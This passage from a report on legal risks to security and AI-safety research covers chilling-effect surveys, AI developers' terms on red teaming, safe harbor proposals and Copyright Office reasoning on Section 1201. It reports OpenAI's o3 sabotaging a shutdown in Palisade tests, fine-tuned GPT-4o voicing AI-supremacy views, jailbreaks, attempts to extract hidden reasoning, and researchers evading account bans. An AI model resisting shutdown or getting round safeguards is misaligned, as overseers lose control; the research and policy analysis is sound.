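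Some businesses object to uninvited testing altogether. Patrick Schönowski of the Deutscher Mittelstandsbund, which represents small and medium-sized German companies, warned that hackers might alter data or make it public, damaging a company's reputation, and added that small firms may lack the money to fix a flaw. Petersen and colleagues reply that criminals or foreign states may already know about the same flaw, so punishing the person who reports it doesn't make customers safer. They accept that researchers should go public only as a last resort and should withhold technical details until the company has fixed the problem. A firm that can't afford the repair would still be in a difficult position, though its customers would be too if nobody told them about the flaw.

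Industry is divided on legal protections for security research. The German internet industry association eco welcomed the draft's clearer line between legal and illegal testing. The German carmakers' trade association has asked the government to resume the reform, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*. American carmakers opposed the copyright exemption for vehicle research in 2015.

Other critics thought the German draft protected researchers too little. AG Kritis, a group of experts on critical infrastructure, objected that researchers might win in court but would still face house searches, seized equipment and the cost of a trial (heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*). It suggested making intent to cause harm part of the offense, so that prosecutors would have to consider a researcher's purpose before bringing charges. Austria has a comparable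 rule, which requires an intention to spy or to use the data. Under such rules, however, someone who breaks into a hospital's records out of curiosity, with no plan to harm anyone or use what they see, might commit no offense.

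## What is known about how much research is deterred

Governments and companies have adopted legal protections partly because researchers say that legal risk keeps them from useful work. When people drop, narrow or keep quiet about lawful research because they fear the consequences, lawyers call it a chilling effect. Several studies have found signs of one, but nobody has measured its size well. Part of the difficulty is that the debate often mixes up four different things:

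- threats that companies make
- lawsuits that they file
- research that people abandon
- flaws that stay unfixed

Legal threats, lawsuits, abandoned projects and unfixed flaws can each occur without the others. Digilock threatened Giese but withdrew its letter without suing. A student may abandon a project without ever hearing from a lawyer. A flaw may stay open because nobody looked for it, the finder kept it secret, or the company did not act on a report.

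### Asking 75 companies for permission

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, published in 2017 by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, was an early attempt to measure the problem. For the study, four security researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test a consumer product, such as a printer, a drone or a smart home device. Two of the researchers were well-known academics and two worked independently. They emailed first, and three of them sent a letter to the legal department if nobody answered.

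Fifteen companies gave permission and five refused. Ten started a conversation that produced no decision, and 39 never replied. The team ended the other six exchanges itself, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written contact. Of the 15 that agreed, only two set no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a nondisclosure agreement.

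Companies answered 30 of 38 requests for permission from academics, but only 6 of 37 from independent researchers. Excluding exchanges that the team ended and companies that might never have received a request, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. The team suspected that companies favored academics because they worry about how it looks to threaten a university, hope to recruit its students, or expect academics to be more willing to coordinate publication.

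There were only two researchers of each type, so personal reputation could explain some of the gap. The academics also happened to contact more companies that already had a vulnerability disclosure policy (15 of their 33, compared with 3 of the independents' 20), and companies with a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree.

The results show how hard it is to get permission in advance, which some legal protections require. A company's lawyers have little reason to give up legal claims for a stranger. But a company that ignores a request has not threatened anyone, and it might never object to the test.

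The team also had trouble recruiting people to send the requests. Three researchers agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they often dealt with, some of which funded their projects. Counting lawsuits would not measure that kind of pressure.

### Threats, fear and abandoned projects

The San Diego team also invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 vulnerability researchers gave usable answers. About half had feared legal action over their work, and 22% had received a legal threat, but only two had been defendants in court.

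Just over 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. The survey listed this reason with four others, such as a lack of data or time, to avoid leading people toward it. Respondents were still 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others.

The size of the effect depended on how the question was worded, though. Only about 26% of the whole sample said that fear of legal action had stopped or changed a project, a question put only to people who had felt that fear. But a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Some may have considered this ordinary planning rather than fear. One respondent described checking for likely legal consequences as a routine step in choosing a project.

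In written comments, more than 15 people said they had stopped working on a target. One had "sat on a vuln for a decade", and others had destroyed their notes or published anonymously. Some people who received threats removed a product's name or took down their files, but one published because the company had tried to scare them.

### The laws that researchers worry about

Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, examined these decisions more closely by interviewing 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, and eight lawyers and other professionals who support them. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades.

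Contract law, particularly terms of service, was the most common concern, according to *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a Lawfare article about the study. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third, followed by defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers can face accusations of fraud when they hide their identity or create accounts with false details.

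This ranking reflects how often people mentioned each area of law, not how much damage it had done. Terms of service apply to almost every product, so nearly every researcher encounters them, but companies seldom sue over minor breaches. The frequent mentions of terms of service still matter because the main American reforms have done little to limit contract claims, as hiQ's loss to LinkedIn showed.

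Participants described dropping projects, withholding results and avoiding whole areas of research, although some carried on despite the risk. Others stockpiled flaws they were afraid to report. Three had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post on disclose.io's blog. A stockpiled flaw can be more dangerous than one nobody has found, because a criminal or a foreign government could steal or buy the details while the product remains unfixed.

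The interviews cannot show what share of researchers have had such experiences. The call for volunteers in Park's *Research on legal risk experiences* asked for people who had needed to think seriously about legal risks, even if nothing came of it, so someone who had never worried about the law had no reason to respond. Pisaniello and colleagues caution that their data do not support quantitative comparisons.

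### Fear compared with behavior

A survey from a federal project shows how much researchers' fears can differ from their behavior. In September 2015, NTIA, the agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, brought together companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss how people report security flaws. Volunteers from one of the project's working groups wrote two questionnaires and put them online for anyone to answer, according to Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016). The questionnaire for researchers drew 414 responses, about half of them from the United States.

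In NTIA's survey report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% of respondents gave fear of a legal threat as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw. But 92% typically reported flaws to the vendor or a third party, and only 4% typically told nobody. The working group concluded that legal fear was "not a barrier per se" but might change how people disclosed flaws.

That conclusion applies only to people who have already found something. The questionnaire had no question about whether legal risk had kept them from looking. Its questions also covered usual behavior, so a person who reported nine flaws and withheld the tenth would have counted as someone who reports. The working group expected its respondents to be unusually familiar with disclosure, and anyone who had left the field because of a threat was unlikely to answer.

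*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), the most recent survey, found that many people resist legal threats. The two journalists received answers from 90 security researchers and 22 reporters between December 2025 and January 2026. About half of each group had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, 73% consulted a lawyer and 63% did not retract or change their work.

| Survey | Who answered | Received a legal threat | Faced a lawsuit | Effect on research |
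|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 people who answered an open online form | Not asked | Not asked | 60% hesitated to report flaws because of legal fears; 4% typically told nobody |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 of 1,369 people invited from mailing lists | 22% | 2 people | 38% avoided a target because of legal concerns |
| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists who answered a public call | 52% of researchers | 8% of those reporting legal threats | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work |

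The surveys in the table differ too much to show that threats more than doubled between 2017 and 2026. The San Diego team invited people to a survey about the challenges of their work, while Doe and Whittaker advertised theirs as a survey about threats. Doe and Whittaker's question also covered threats against a respondent's employer.

### Why the public archive cannot show a trend

The archive *Research Threats* covers a longer period than any of the surveys. Its 75 confirmed incidents run from August 2000 to May 2026. Eight are dated 2015 and none are dated 2018 or 2025, though companies may still have made threats in those two years.

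The archive is missing known cases. It has no entries for Fizz, DJI or Digilock, which all sent letters that became public, and none matching the threats that Blaze and Bellovin described in their 2026 petition. It relies partly on readers to suggest additions, so a year may have few entries because readers suggested few.

The entries are also hard to compare. Missouri's accusations against Renaud appear twice, and an arrest in Budapest in 2017 appears under 2019. The archive dates the Modern Solution case to 2024, the year of the conviction, although police searched the programmer's home in 2021. The list includes lawsuits and arrests, but also a dispute over web addresses containing the chip designer Arm's name and a bank's closure of a customer's credit card. The compilers put McDanel on a separate list of people whose conduct "crossed the line", even though the government later conceded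 that his conviction was a mistake.

Even a complete list of public threats would not show how often research leads to a threat without a count of the people doing research, or of the tests they ran, in the same period. If threats doubled while research grew tenfold, the average project would be less likely to draw a threat than before.

The public cases are also a skewed sample, because a letter that frightens a researcher into silence is much less likely to reach the archive than one the researcher resists. The sample therefore probably makes legal threats look less effective than they are, and it is weak evidence of how common they are.

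### The case for doubting a large effect

Security research has grown greatly despite the legal risk. *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018), from the bug bounty host HackerOne, reported a tenfold increase in registered users over two years, and *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) reported more than one million users. Such growth would be surprising if the law were stopping most people from doing this work.

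Final judgments against good-faith researchers are also rare. In *The Cyber* (2017), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group that wants to reform the CFAA, called prosecutions of researchers for their research "extremely rare" and knew of only Auernheimer's. CDT had overlooked McDanel's, but neither conviction survived an appeal. The law has since become more favorable to researchers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) describes the long-standing legal risks as better understood and in some respects "considerably improved".

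Self-reported fear may overstate how much people change their behavior. Reporting fear in a survey is easy, and respondents may hope that a high figure will help change the law. Campaigners also commission some of the surveys. In a 2020 survey for a trade body and the CyberUp Campaign, 80% of the British security professionals surveyed had worried about breaking the law, but only 46 people from 11 organizations took part, according to ITPro's *80% of cyber professionals say the Computer Misuse Act is working against*. The CyberUp Campaign later estimated that Britain might have lost 16,850 security professionals to countries with more permissive laws, but a survey of opinions can't support a claim that large.

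Legal threats are not the only reason many flaws stay unfixed. About a quarter of the 1,698 people in HackerOne's 2018 survey had not reported a flaw because the company gave them no way to do so (Dissent, 2018, *25 per cent of hackers don't report bugs*). In HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), 38% blamed "threatening legal language" for flaws they had not reported. HackerOne sells a remedy for both problems, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Even reported flaws may not be fixed. *Above the Parapets* notes that Anthropic had reported finding 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, of which only 97 had been patched at the time.

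### Why deterred research is hard to see

The growth figures come largely from research that companies have invited through bug bounty programs. That research could increase while research on the products of companies that make threats declines. One person in the San Diego survey described avoiding such companies. Some of the growth may also have resulted from the legal protections, in which case it can't show that they were unnecessary.

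The small number of court cases is weak evidence that little research is deterred, because a company that stops research with a threatening letter has no need to sue. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) pointed out that nobody outside the government knew how many researchers had been under investigation. Researchers it interviewed said that legal risk affected when and how they did some of their work.

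Employers and universities can also stop a project before any company hears about it. For example, New America's technology institute limited its own product tests. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, some people retracted their work because their employer did not want to fight or risk a lawsuit. Researchers told Park and Thomas that some university lawyers defended them against legal threats, while others undermined them. A survey that asks only about personal fear will miss researchers who were willing to continue but whose employers stopped them.

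If advocates treat the absence of visible cases as proof that research is being deterred, no evidence could count against this reply. The surveys and interviews show that legal risk stops some research, but they cannot establish how much, or whether the amount has fallen since the law improved.

### What a better study would measure

A better study would start with a defined group, such as everyone who presented at certain security conferences over ten years, including people who later left the field. It would follow their projects from the first idea and record why each one changed or ended. This would make it possible to calculate how often projects are abandoned and to distinguish legal risk from other reasons, such as lack of money, time or interest. Asking about specific projects would also reduce the problem in the San Diego survey, where similar questions about fear and avoidance produced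 different answers.

A project that stops early often leaves emails or a file with university lawyers, legal clinics or ethics boards, even if nothing about it is public. These offices could also report how many projects they reviewed, how many threats they saw and what the outcomes were, without naming anyone. Their figures would still omit independent researchers, who appear to have the least support.

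Researchers could use changes in the law, such as the 2018 expansion of the copyright exemption, to test whether the law deters research. They could compare how many flaws were reported before and after the change in newly covered hospital and industrial equipment, and in consumer devices that the exemption already covered. If copyright law had been deterring research, reports on the newly covered equipment should have risen faster. The study would have to account for other causes of an increase, such as a publicized attack on a hospital, and it would not measure how much research contracts or the CFAA still discouraged.

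Measuring the harm to the public would require knowing when someone discovered each withheld flaw, when the company fixed it, and whether an attacker used it in between. The harm from abandoned research is harder to measure because nobody knows what the research would have found, but later discoveries in the same product could give a rough estimate.

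## AI companies' terms and the testing of closed models

In interviews with Park and Thomas, researchers raised contract law, mainly terms of service, more often than any other legal concern. Anyone who tests a closed AI model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, has to accept such terms.

A person who buys an electronic lock can take it apart at home without telling the manufacturer. But a closed model stays on the developer's servers. To use it, a tester opens an account and agrees to a contract, and every question and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can watch the research as it happens and can end it by closing the account, without taking legal action.

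Misalignment testers look for goals or behavior that the developer did not intend, such as deception or sabotage. A tester might give a model a task, let it find out that someone plans to switch it off, and see whether it interferes. Because a model's answers vary, the tester has a program repeat the scenario hundreds of times with small changes. Some researchers also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, to see what else about it changes. Others rely on the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer, which may show signs of a plan to deceive. A developer's monitoring software can flag much of this testing as an attack.

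A developer can also change what a tester sees without closing the account. In June 2026 Anthropic planned hidden limits on using its new model, Claude Fable 5, to develop other AI models. After researchers objected, the company apologized and made the limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Hidden limits could spoil a study because a tester who got a poor answer would not know whether the model was incapable or the developer had restricted it.

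### The complaint of 2024

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, made the first detailed case that AI companies' terms discourage independent safety research. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) They compared seven developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each one they asked whether outsiders could:

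- query the model through a public API, an interface that lets programs send it questions
- see more than its final answers
- apply to a program for researchers
- earn bounties for security flaws
- rely on a legal safe harbor
- find out how the company enforced its rules
- get a justification for enforcement
- appeal

No company did all eight. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the group found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies. Most of the companies prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The legal safe harbors that existed mostly covered traditional security flaws, so a researcher who found a way into another customer's account could have better protection than one who showed that the model would write hate speech.

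To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell what the researchers had typed or whether the companies had a good reason for the suspensions.

The artist Reid Southen allowed the group to describe his case. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus had shown what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this account of the dispute is first-hand but not independent.

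Midjourney also changed its terms, warning users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning did not mention research. But the only way to show that a model reproduces copyrighted images is to get it to produce some, so the warning could easily worry someone doing what Southen had done. His case concerned copyright, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a test for deception or sabotage.

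The rest of the evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to others before starting, showed sensitive findings only to close contacts, or chose milder attacks than the ones that worried them most. Some felt that knowing an OpenAI employee made it easier to get into the company's research programs. The group acknowledged that the sample was skewed because it left out people who had decided not to do safety research at all. The group also reported that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to test its models. The Copyright Office considered similar evidence in 2024 before refusing an exemption for AI research.

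The group observed that researchers concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2. Anyone could download Llama 2 and test it on their own computer without an account that Meta could suspend. But results from Llama 2 do not show how another company's closed model behaves, and millions of people may be using that model.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect good-faith testers from CFAA, Section 1201 and contract claims, much as GitHub's policy protects security researchers. It would cover tests of any model behavior, including output that the usage policy prohibits.

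In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stay away from other people's data. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave the companies "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. The group instead wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court afterward.

A legal promise would not have helped Southen, because Midjourney suspended him without suing. The second proposal, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test a model in good faith. It has four parts:

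- The company does not restrict research because the results might be against its interests.
- It runs an access program in which independent reviewers assess proposals promptly and openly.
- It offers a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts.
- It restores the account if the work turns out to have been good-faith research.

A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder for a company to keep than a promise not to sue them. The company has to revisit the promise not to sue only if a dispute arises. To avoid suspending a researcher, its monitoring system has to treat the researcher's account differently from any other account that sends the same prompts.

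The group proposed letting trusted outsiders vouch for researchers. A university or nonprofit would approve its own researchers, give them access through its own API keys (the codes that identify a customer's programs), and take responsibility for any misuse. The group suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which AI companies already gave researchers credits. It admitted that companies might accept only a handful of partners or leave out their critics. Vouching also favors people who belong to an institution, because an independent researcher would have to persuade one to take responsibility for a stranger's work. Some university lawyers are already reluctant to support their own staff.

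### The companies' response

The group released the paper with an open letter signed by hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates. OpenAI had already extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft of the proposal. The word "academic" left it unclear whether the second category covered people outside universities. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a blog post announcing the letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named Cohere as the other partial exception. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Neither policy guaranteed that a researcher could keep an account.

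Six months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem in text before answering but showed users only a summary of that text. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI emailed people who tried to get the model to reveal the rest, telling them to stop or risk losing access. Some recipients said they had only used the phrase "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programs for AI at Mozilla, complained that the warnings got in the way of safety research.

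OpenAI had explained that it wanted to read the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and so did not want to train the model to make that reasoning fit for users to see. It also cited competitive advantage. The first reason is serious, because training a model to write presentable reasoning could teach it to hide what it is doing. But it also explains why outsiders would want to read the reasoning, since without access they cannot check what OpenAI reports about it.

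### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a usage policy for all users, plus separate contracts for consumers and API users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, an online record of changes to companies' terms. The table compares the rules with what misalignment testing needs.

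| What the test needs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated provocative scenarios | "Model evaluation" allowed; "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards prohibited | Prior authorization needed to bypass guardrails or instruct the model to produce harmful outputs |
| Automated queries | Through the API; no automated extraction from the consumer service | With an API key |
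| Training another model on the answers | Prohibited if the model is meant to replace OpenAI's | Prior authorization needed |
| Reasoning text | No extracting "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards | No specific rule in the usage policy |
| Publication | API contract limits use of OpenAI's name | Consumer terms prohibit conduct that risks "reputational harms" |

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the phrase covers any misalignment experiment that OpenAI did not request, yet the same policy allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within its limits. OpenAI could therefore treat a study of how often a model lies as unsolicited testing, even if the researcher considers it evaluation. OpenAI may have meant to stop people from using its models to test someone else's systems uninvited, but a separate rule against compromising other people's property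 already covers the most serious cases.

OpenAI's January 2025 policy prohibited circumventing safeguards but explicitly exempted red teaming that OpenAI supported and research that followed its publication policy. By October 29, 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited unsolicited safety testing, and the current version has no general exception for researchers. OpenAI may instead grant "specific partners" an exception for a particular use, and it gives national security work as an example.

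Anthropic's wording is less restrictive for some misalignment tests. A tester who gives Claude a log file recording Claude's own mistake, to see whether it deletes the entry, has not bypassed a guardrail or instructed the model to do anything harmful. Asking Claude to play a character who sabotages its employer is closer to a violation. Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. That could cover hundreds of runs in which a tester threatens a model with deletion, although a researcher with a good reason could argue that the threats were not "needless." People doing security or life sciences work can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but the policy names no such program for misalignment research.

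The rules on fine-tuning depend on the service. Under OpenAI's May 2025 contract for businesses and developers, customers may use a model's outputs to fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for this purpose. Training a separate model on the outputs is riskier, though a small research model built to study how deception develops would probably not count as a substitute for OpenAI's products. Anthropic's usage policy applies whether or not the new model is a substitute, so the same project would need authorization if it used Claude's answers. Anthropic's API contract also prohibits reverse engineering, as ConductAtlas records.

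The rules on publication are vague. OpenAI's API contract forbids customers to put OpenAI's name on their "websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. Taken literally, this could stop a research group from naming the company it tested on its own website. The clause is headed "No Publicity", which suggests OpenAI had advertising in mind. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A paper showing that Claude deceives people could cause such harm. To use the clause against such a paper, Anthropic would have to argue that it covers what people write about the service as well as how they use it. The clause does not apply to researchers who work through the API.

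Those consumer terms also complicate testing. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but Anthropic may still train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, and those systems might flag a provocative test. If a later model has learned from the test, its good behavior in the same scenario may show only that it recognizes the scenario.

Google's rules are harder to piece together. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers as they stood in November 2025. It found that Google's rules were spread across terms for the Gemini API, terms for its APIs in general, and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which it described as broad and vague. Google had few specific clauses in each area, but like the others it had rules against abusing its platform. The December 2024 version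 of its policy allows Google to make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes, but a researcher cannot know beforehand whether it will.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the providers' terms would prohibit research into breaking models' guardrails, despite its importance. They proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with ethical oversight. They studied the documents and did not interview researchers, so their results show what the terms prohibit but not whether the terms have led anyone to change a project.

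### What happens after a breach

Anthropic may warn users it suspects of breaking its rules, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its rules also prohibit opening a new account to get around a ban. OpenAI may suspend consumers who break its rules or whose use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI.

Appeals have improved since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of an appeals process at Anthropic. Anthropic's consumer terms now refer users to one, and OpenAI still offers its own. But neither company's terms give researchers the independent review proposed as part of the technical safe harbor.

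A researcher whose account was mistakenly suspended could recover little money. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A researcher paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much work the suspension had ruined.

The API contract exposes customers to more liability. Neither side normally owes the other for lost profits, but a customer who breaks the restrictions on use may owe OpenAI for them. Total damages still can't exceed a year's payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct. Since a safety test is deliberate, OpenAI could try to argue that breaking the rules to run one was willful misconduct.

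Most disputes with OpenAI would go to private arbitration, so they would seldom produce a public ruling that other researchers could cite. Either side may still ask a court to stop unauthorized use of the service. Under its consumer terms, OpenAI does not waive its right to enforce a rule by failing to enforce it earlier. This weakens the kind of defense hiQ had against LinkedIn, which had known about hiQ's scraping for years. A lab that has run the same kind of test since 2024 without complaint cannot safely assume that OpenAI has accepted it.

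### Why developers enforce the rules

Misuse of a model can look the same as research to the company that runs it. A criminal who wants the model to write malware and a researcher testing whether it will may send the same series of prompts from new accounts, with hundreds of slight variations to see what gets through. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the company cannot see.

The number of accounts involved also makes careful review difficult. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, but not how many belonged to researchers. If one ban in 10,000 hit a genuine researcher, Anthropic would have banned 145 researchers in those six months. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that scan content and behavior for signs of abuse, followed by an assessment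 of the accounts they flag.

Attackers could also read a published exception for research and learn what to claim. Longpre and colleagues accepted that distinguishing researchers from attackers was the main obstacle to a technical safe harbor, but thought that outside reviewers could overcome it. They also warned that the lack of such protection may discourage well-meaning researchers from investigating flaws that malicious users exploit.

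OpenAI restricts training on its models' outputs, arguing that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The restriction also protects the company from competitors, and a researcher cannot tell which concern would guide OpenAI in a particular case.

### Whether the terms deter misalignment research

Researchers have published studies of misalignment in commercial models without any reported legal action. For *Emergent Misalignment*, released in February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. OpenAI published its own research into the effect in June 2025.

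Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. It gave them math problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it did so in 79 of 100. Palisade published the results in 2025 and continued its work.

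Neither study relied on access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. Both produced results that could embarrass OpenAI, and the company's response to the first suggests it found the work useful. The studies are good evidence that OpenAI's terms did not stop people from doing prominent misalignment research through ordinary commercial services. They are weaker evidence about the present rules, because both came out before the October 2025 policy, and they do not show how OpenAI applies its ban on unsolicited safety testing.

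Published studies also cannot show what researchers left out. Palisade could count how often o3 interfered with the shutdown but could not read the model's full reasoning to find out why. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, examined the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models for a September 2025 study in partnership with the company. Outsiders without such an arrangement have to choose questions they can answer from the models' behavior alone. That limit comes as much from the way OpenAI provides its models as from its terms, and a promise not to sue would not remove it.

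The evidence that companies' terms deter researchers comes from the suspensions, the warnings about o1-preview and what researchers told Longpre and colleagues. This evidence is real, but few of the public details concern misalignment. Southen was investigating copyright. OpenAI's warnings went to many kinds of users, some of whom may just have been curious. The researchers described safety testing in general, which includes jailbreaks, and those break the rules more obviously than a scenario that gives a model a chance to lie. Nobody has surveyed misalignment researchers to find out how many dropped a test because of a developer's terms.

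The risk is also greater for researchers the developer doesn't know. A group it already knows can often get a suspension reviewed by writing to someone at the company, while an unknown researcher has to use the ordinary appeals form and may depend on the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues reported that this dependence was itself a reason for caution. Someone with three projects running on one developer's model could lose more from a provocative test than the test may be worth, even if the developer would never have objected.

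## Whether probing an AI model breaks hacking or copyright law

A developer that objects to a test can close the tester's account without going to court. If the test also broke Section 1201 or the CFAA, the developer could sue under federal law or take the matter to prosecutors. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from Section 1201, mainly because it thought the methods researchers had described probably did not violate the section. Its reasoning did not cover the CFAA, and it is less clear whether those methods violate that law.

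### A petition about bias

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that Weiss proposed no wording for the exemption and did not take part in the public hearing. Other groups made most of the argument. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy wanted the exemption to cover harmful outputs in general, such as sexual imagery, impersonation and copied material. The Council's draft text referred to "good-faith AI alignment research".

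A group of academic researchers preferred "trustworthiness" to "alignment" because they considered it the broader and more common term, and the Council adopted the change. Weiss endorsed the wider request. The original petition would have covered a study of racial bias but not a test for deception. The final version probably covered both, since OpenPolicy described its subject as unintended outputs ranging from discrimination to "untrustworthy behavior".

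Supporters wanted a separate exemption because the existing one protects only research into security flaws. A model can discriminate against some users or mislead them without having such a flaw.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists among the panelists Longpre, whose paper a month earlier had proposed safe harbors for AI testing, and Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy, who had helped launch disclose.io. John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the safety of AI systems, and Senator Mark Warner did the same in May. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes Warner's argument that research into harmful outputs is essential to public safety and supports continued innovation.

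The opponents mostly worried that the exemption would affect other products. Two organizations that deal with copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to players and televisions, so a loosely worded exemption might let people unlock those too. ACT, a trade association for app developers, feared damage to "all software markets". Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, argued that legislators should set AI rules, rather than a copyright proceeding.

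Steven Englund, who represented that coalition, raised the objection that mattered most in the end. He said at the hearing that if researchers were dropping projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption would not help them, because the Office cannot excuse a breach of contract.

### What the Register was willing to consider

Before analyzing the request, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, narrowed it to research on generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because all the evidence of difficulty concerned such services, including ChatGPT and Midjourney. Nobody had shown that Section 1201 hindered research on models people could download, such as Meta's Llama 2. She therefore did not need to address the copy-protection groups' fears about disc players, but she also did not rule on AI models inside phones, cars or televisions.

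Perlmutter also found a contradiction in the supporters' draft. It borrowed a condition from the security research exemption, which requires the owner or operator's permission to test someone else's computer. But the supporters' complaint was that AI companies did not give permission. The condition would have made the exemption useless to them, so she considered research without the operator's permission instead.

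She accepted the broad purpose of "trustworthiness". One study in the record had tested prompts on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware to health advice, and the researchers' techniques hardly changed between subjects. She also thought that if the research involved any copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, it would probably qualify as fair use.

It was less clear whether researchers reached a copyrighted work at all. The programs around a model, such as its user interface, are probably protected by copyright, but Perlmutter noted that the copyright status of models themselves was unsettled. A customer may also never reach the model directly, because other programs relay messages between them. She left these points open because she had other reasons to refuse the petition.

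### Accounts

Section 1201 applies only if a technical measure effectively controls access to a work and someone circumvents it. A login system clearly meets the first condition. Perlmutter called it a classic access control, because a user must enter a password or an API key to get in.

The Hacking Policy Council described researchers who opened accounts intending to break the terms, or who opened new ones after a ban. The academics mentioned using a different credit card and phone number, or a colleague's account. In each case the researcher entered a valid credential and the login system worked as designed. Most trial courts that have considered the question hold that using a valid credential this way is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use it.

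Perlmutter followed those courts, adding in a footnote that she was not approving of the conduct. Her conclusion would not cover someone who got in through a back door or otherwise defeated the login system, in which case Section 1201 and other laws could apply. The academics had also referred to getting around a suspension by "some other mechanism", but she did not extend her reasoning to that unspecified method.

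### Rate limits

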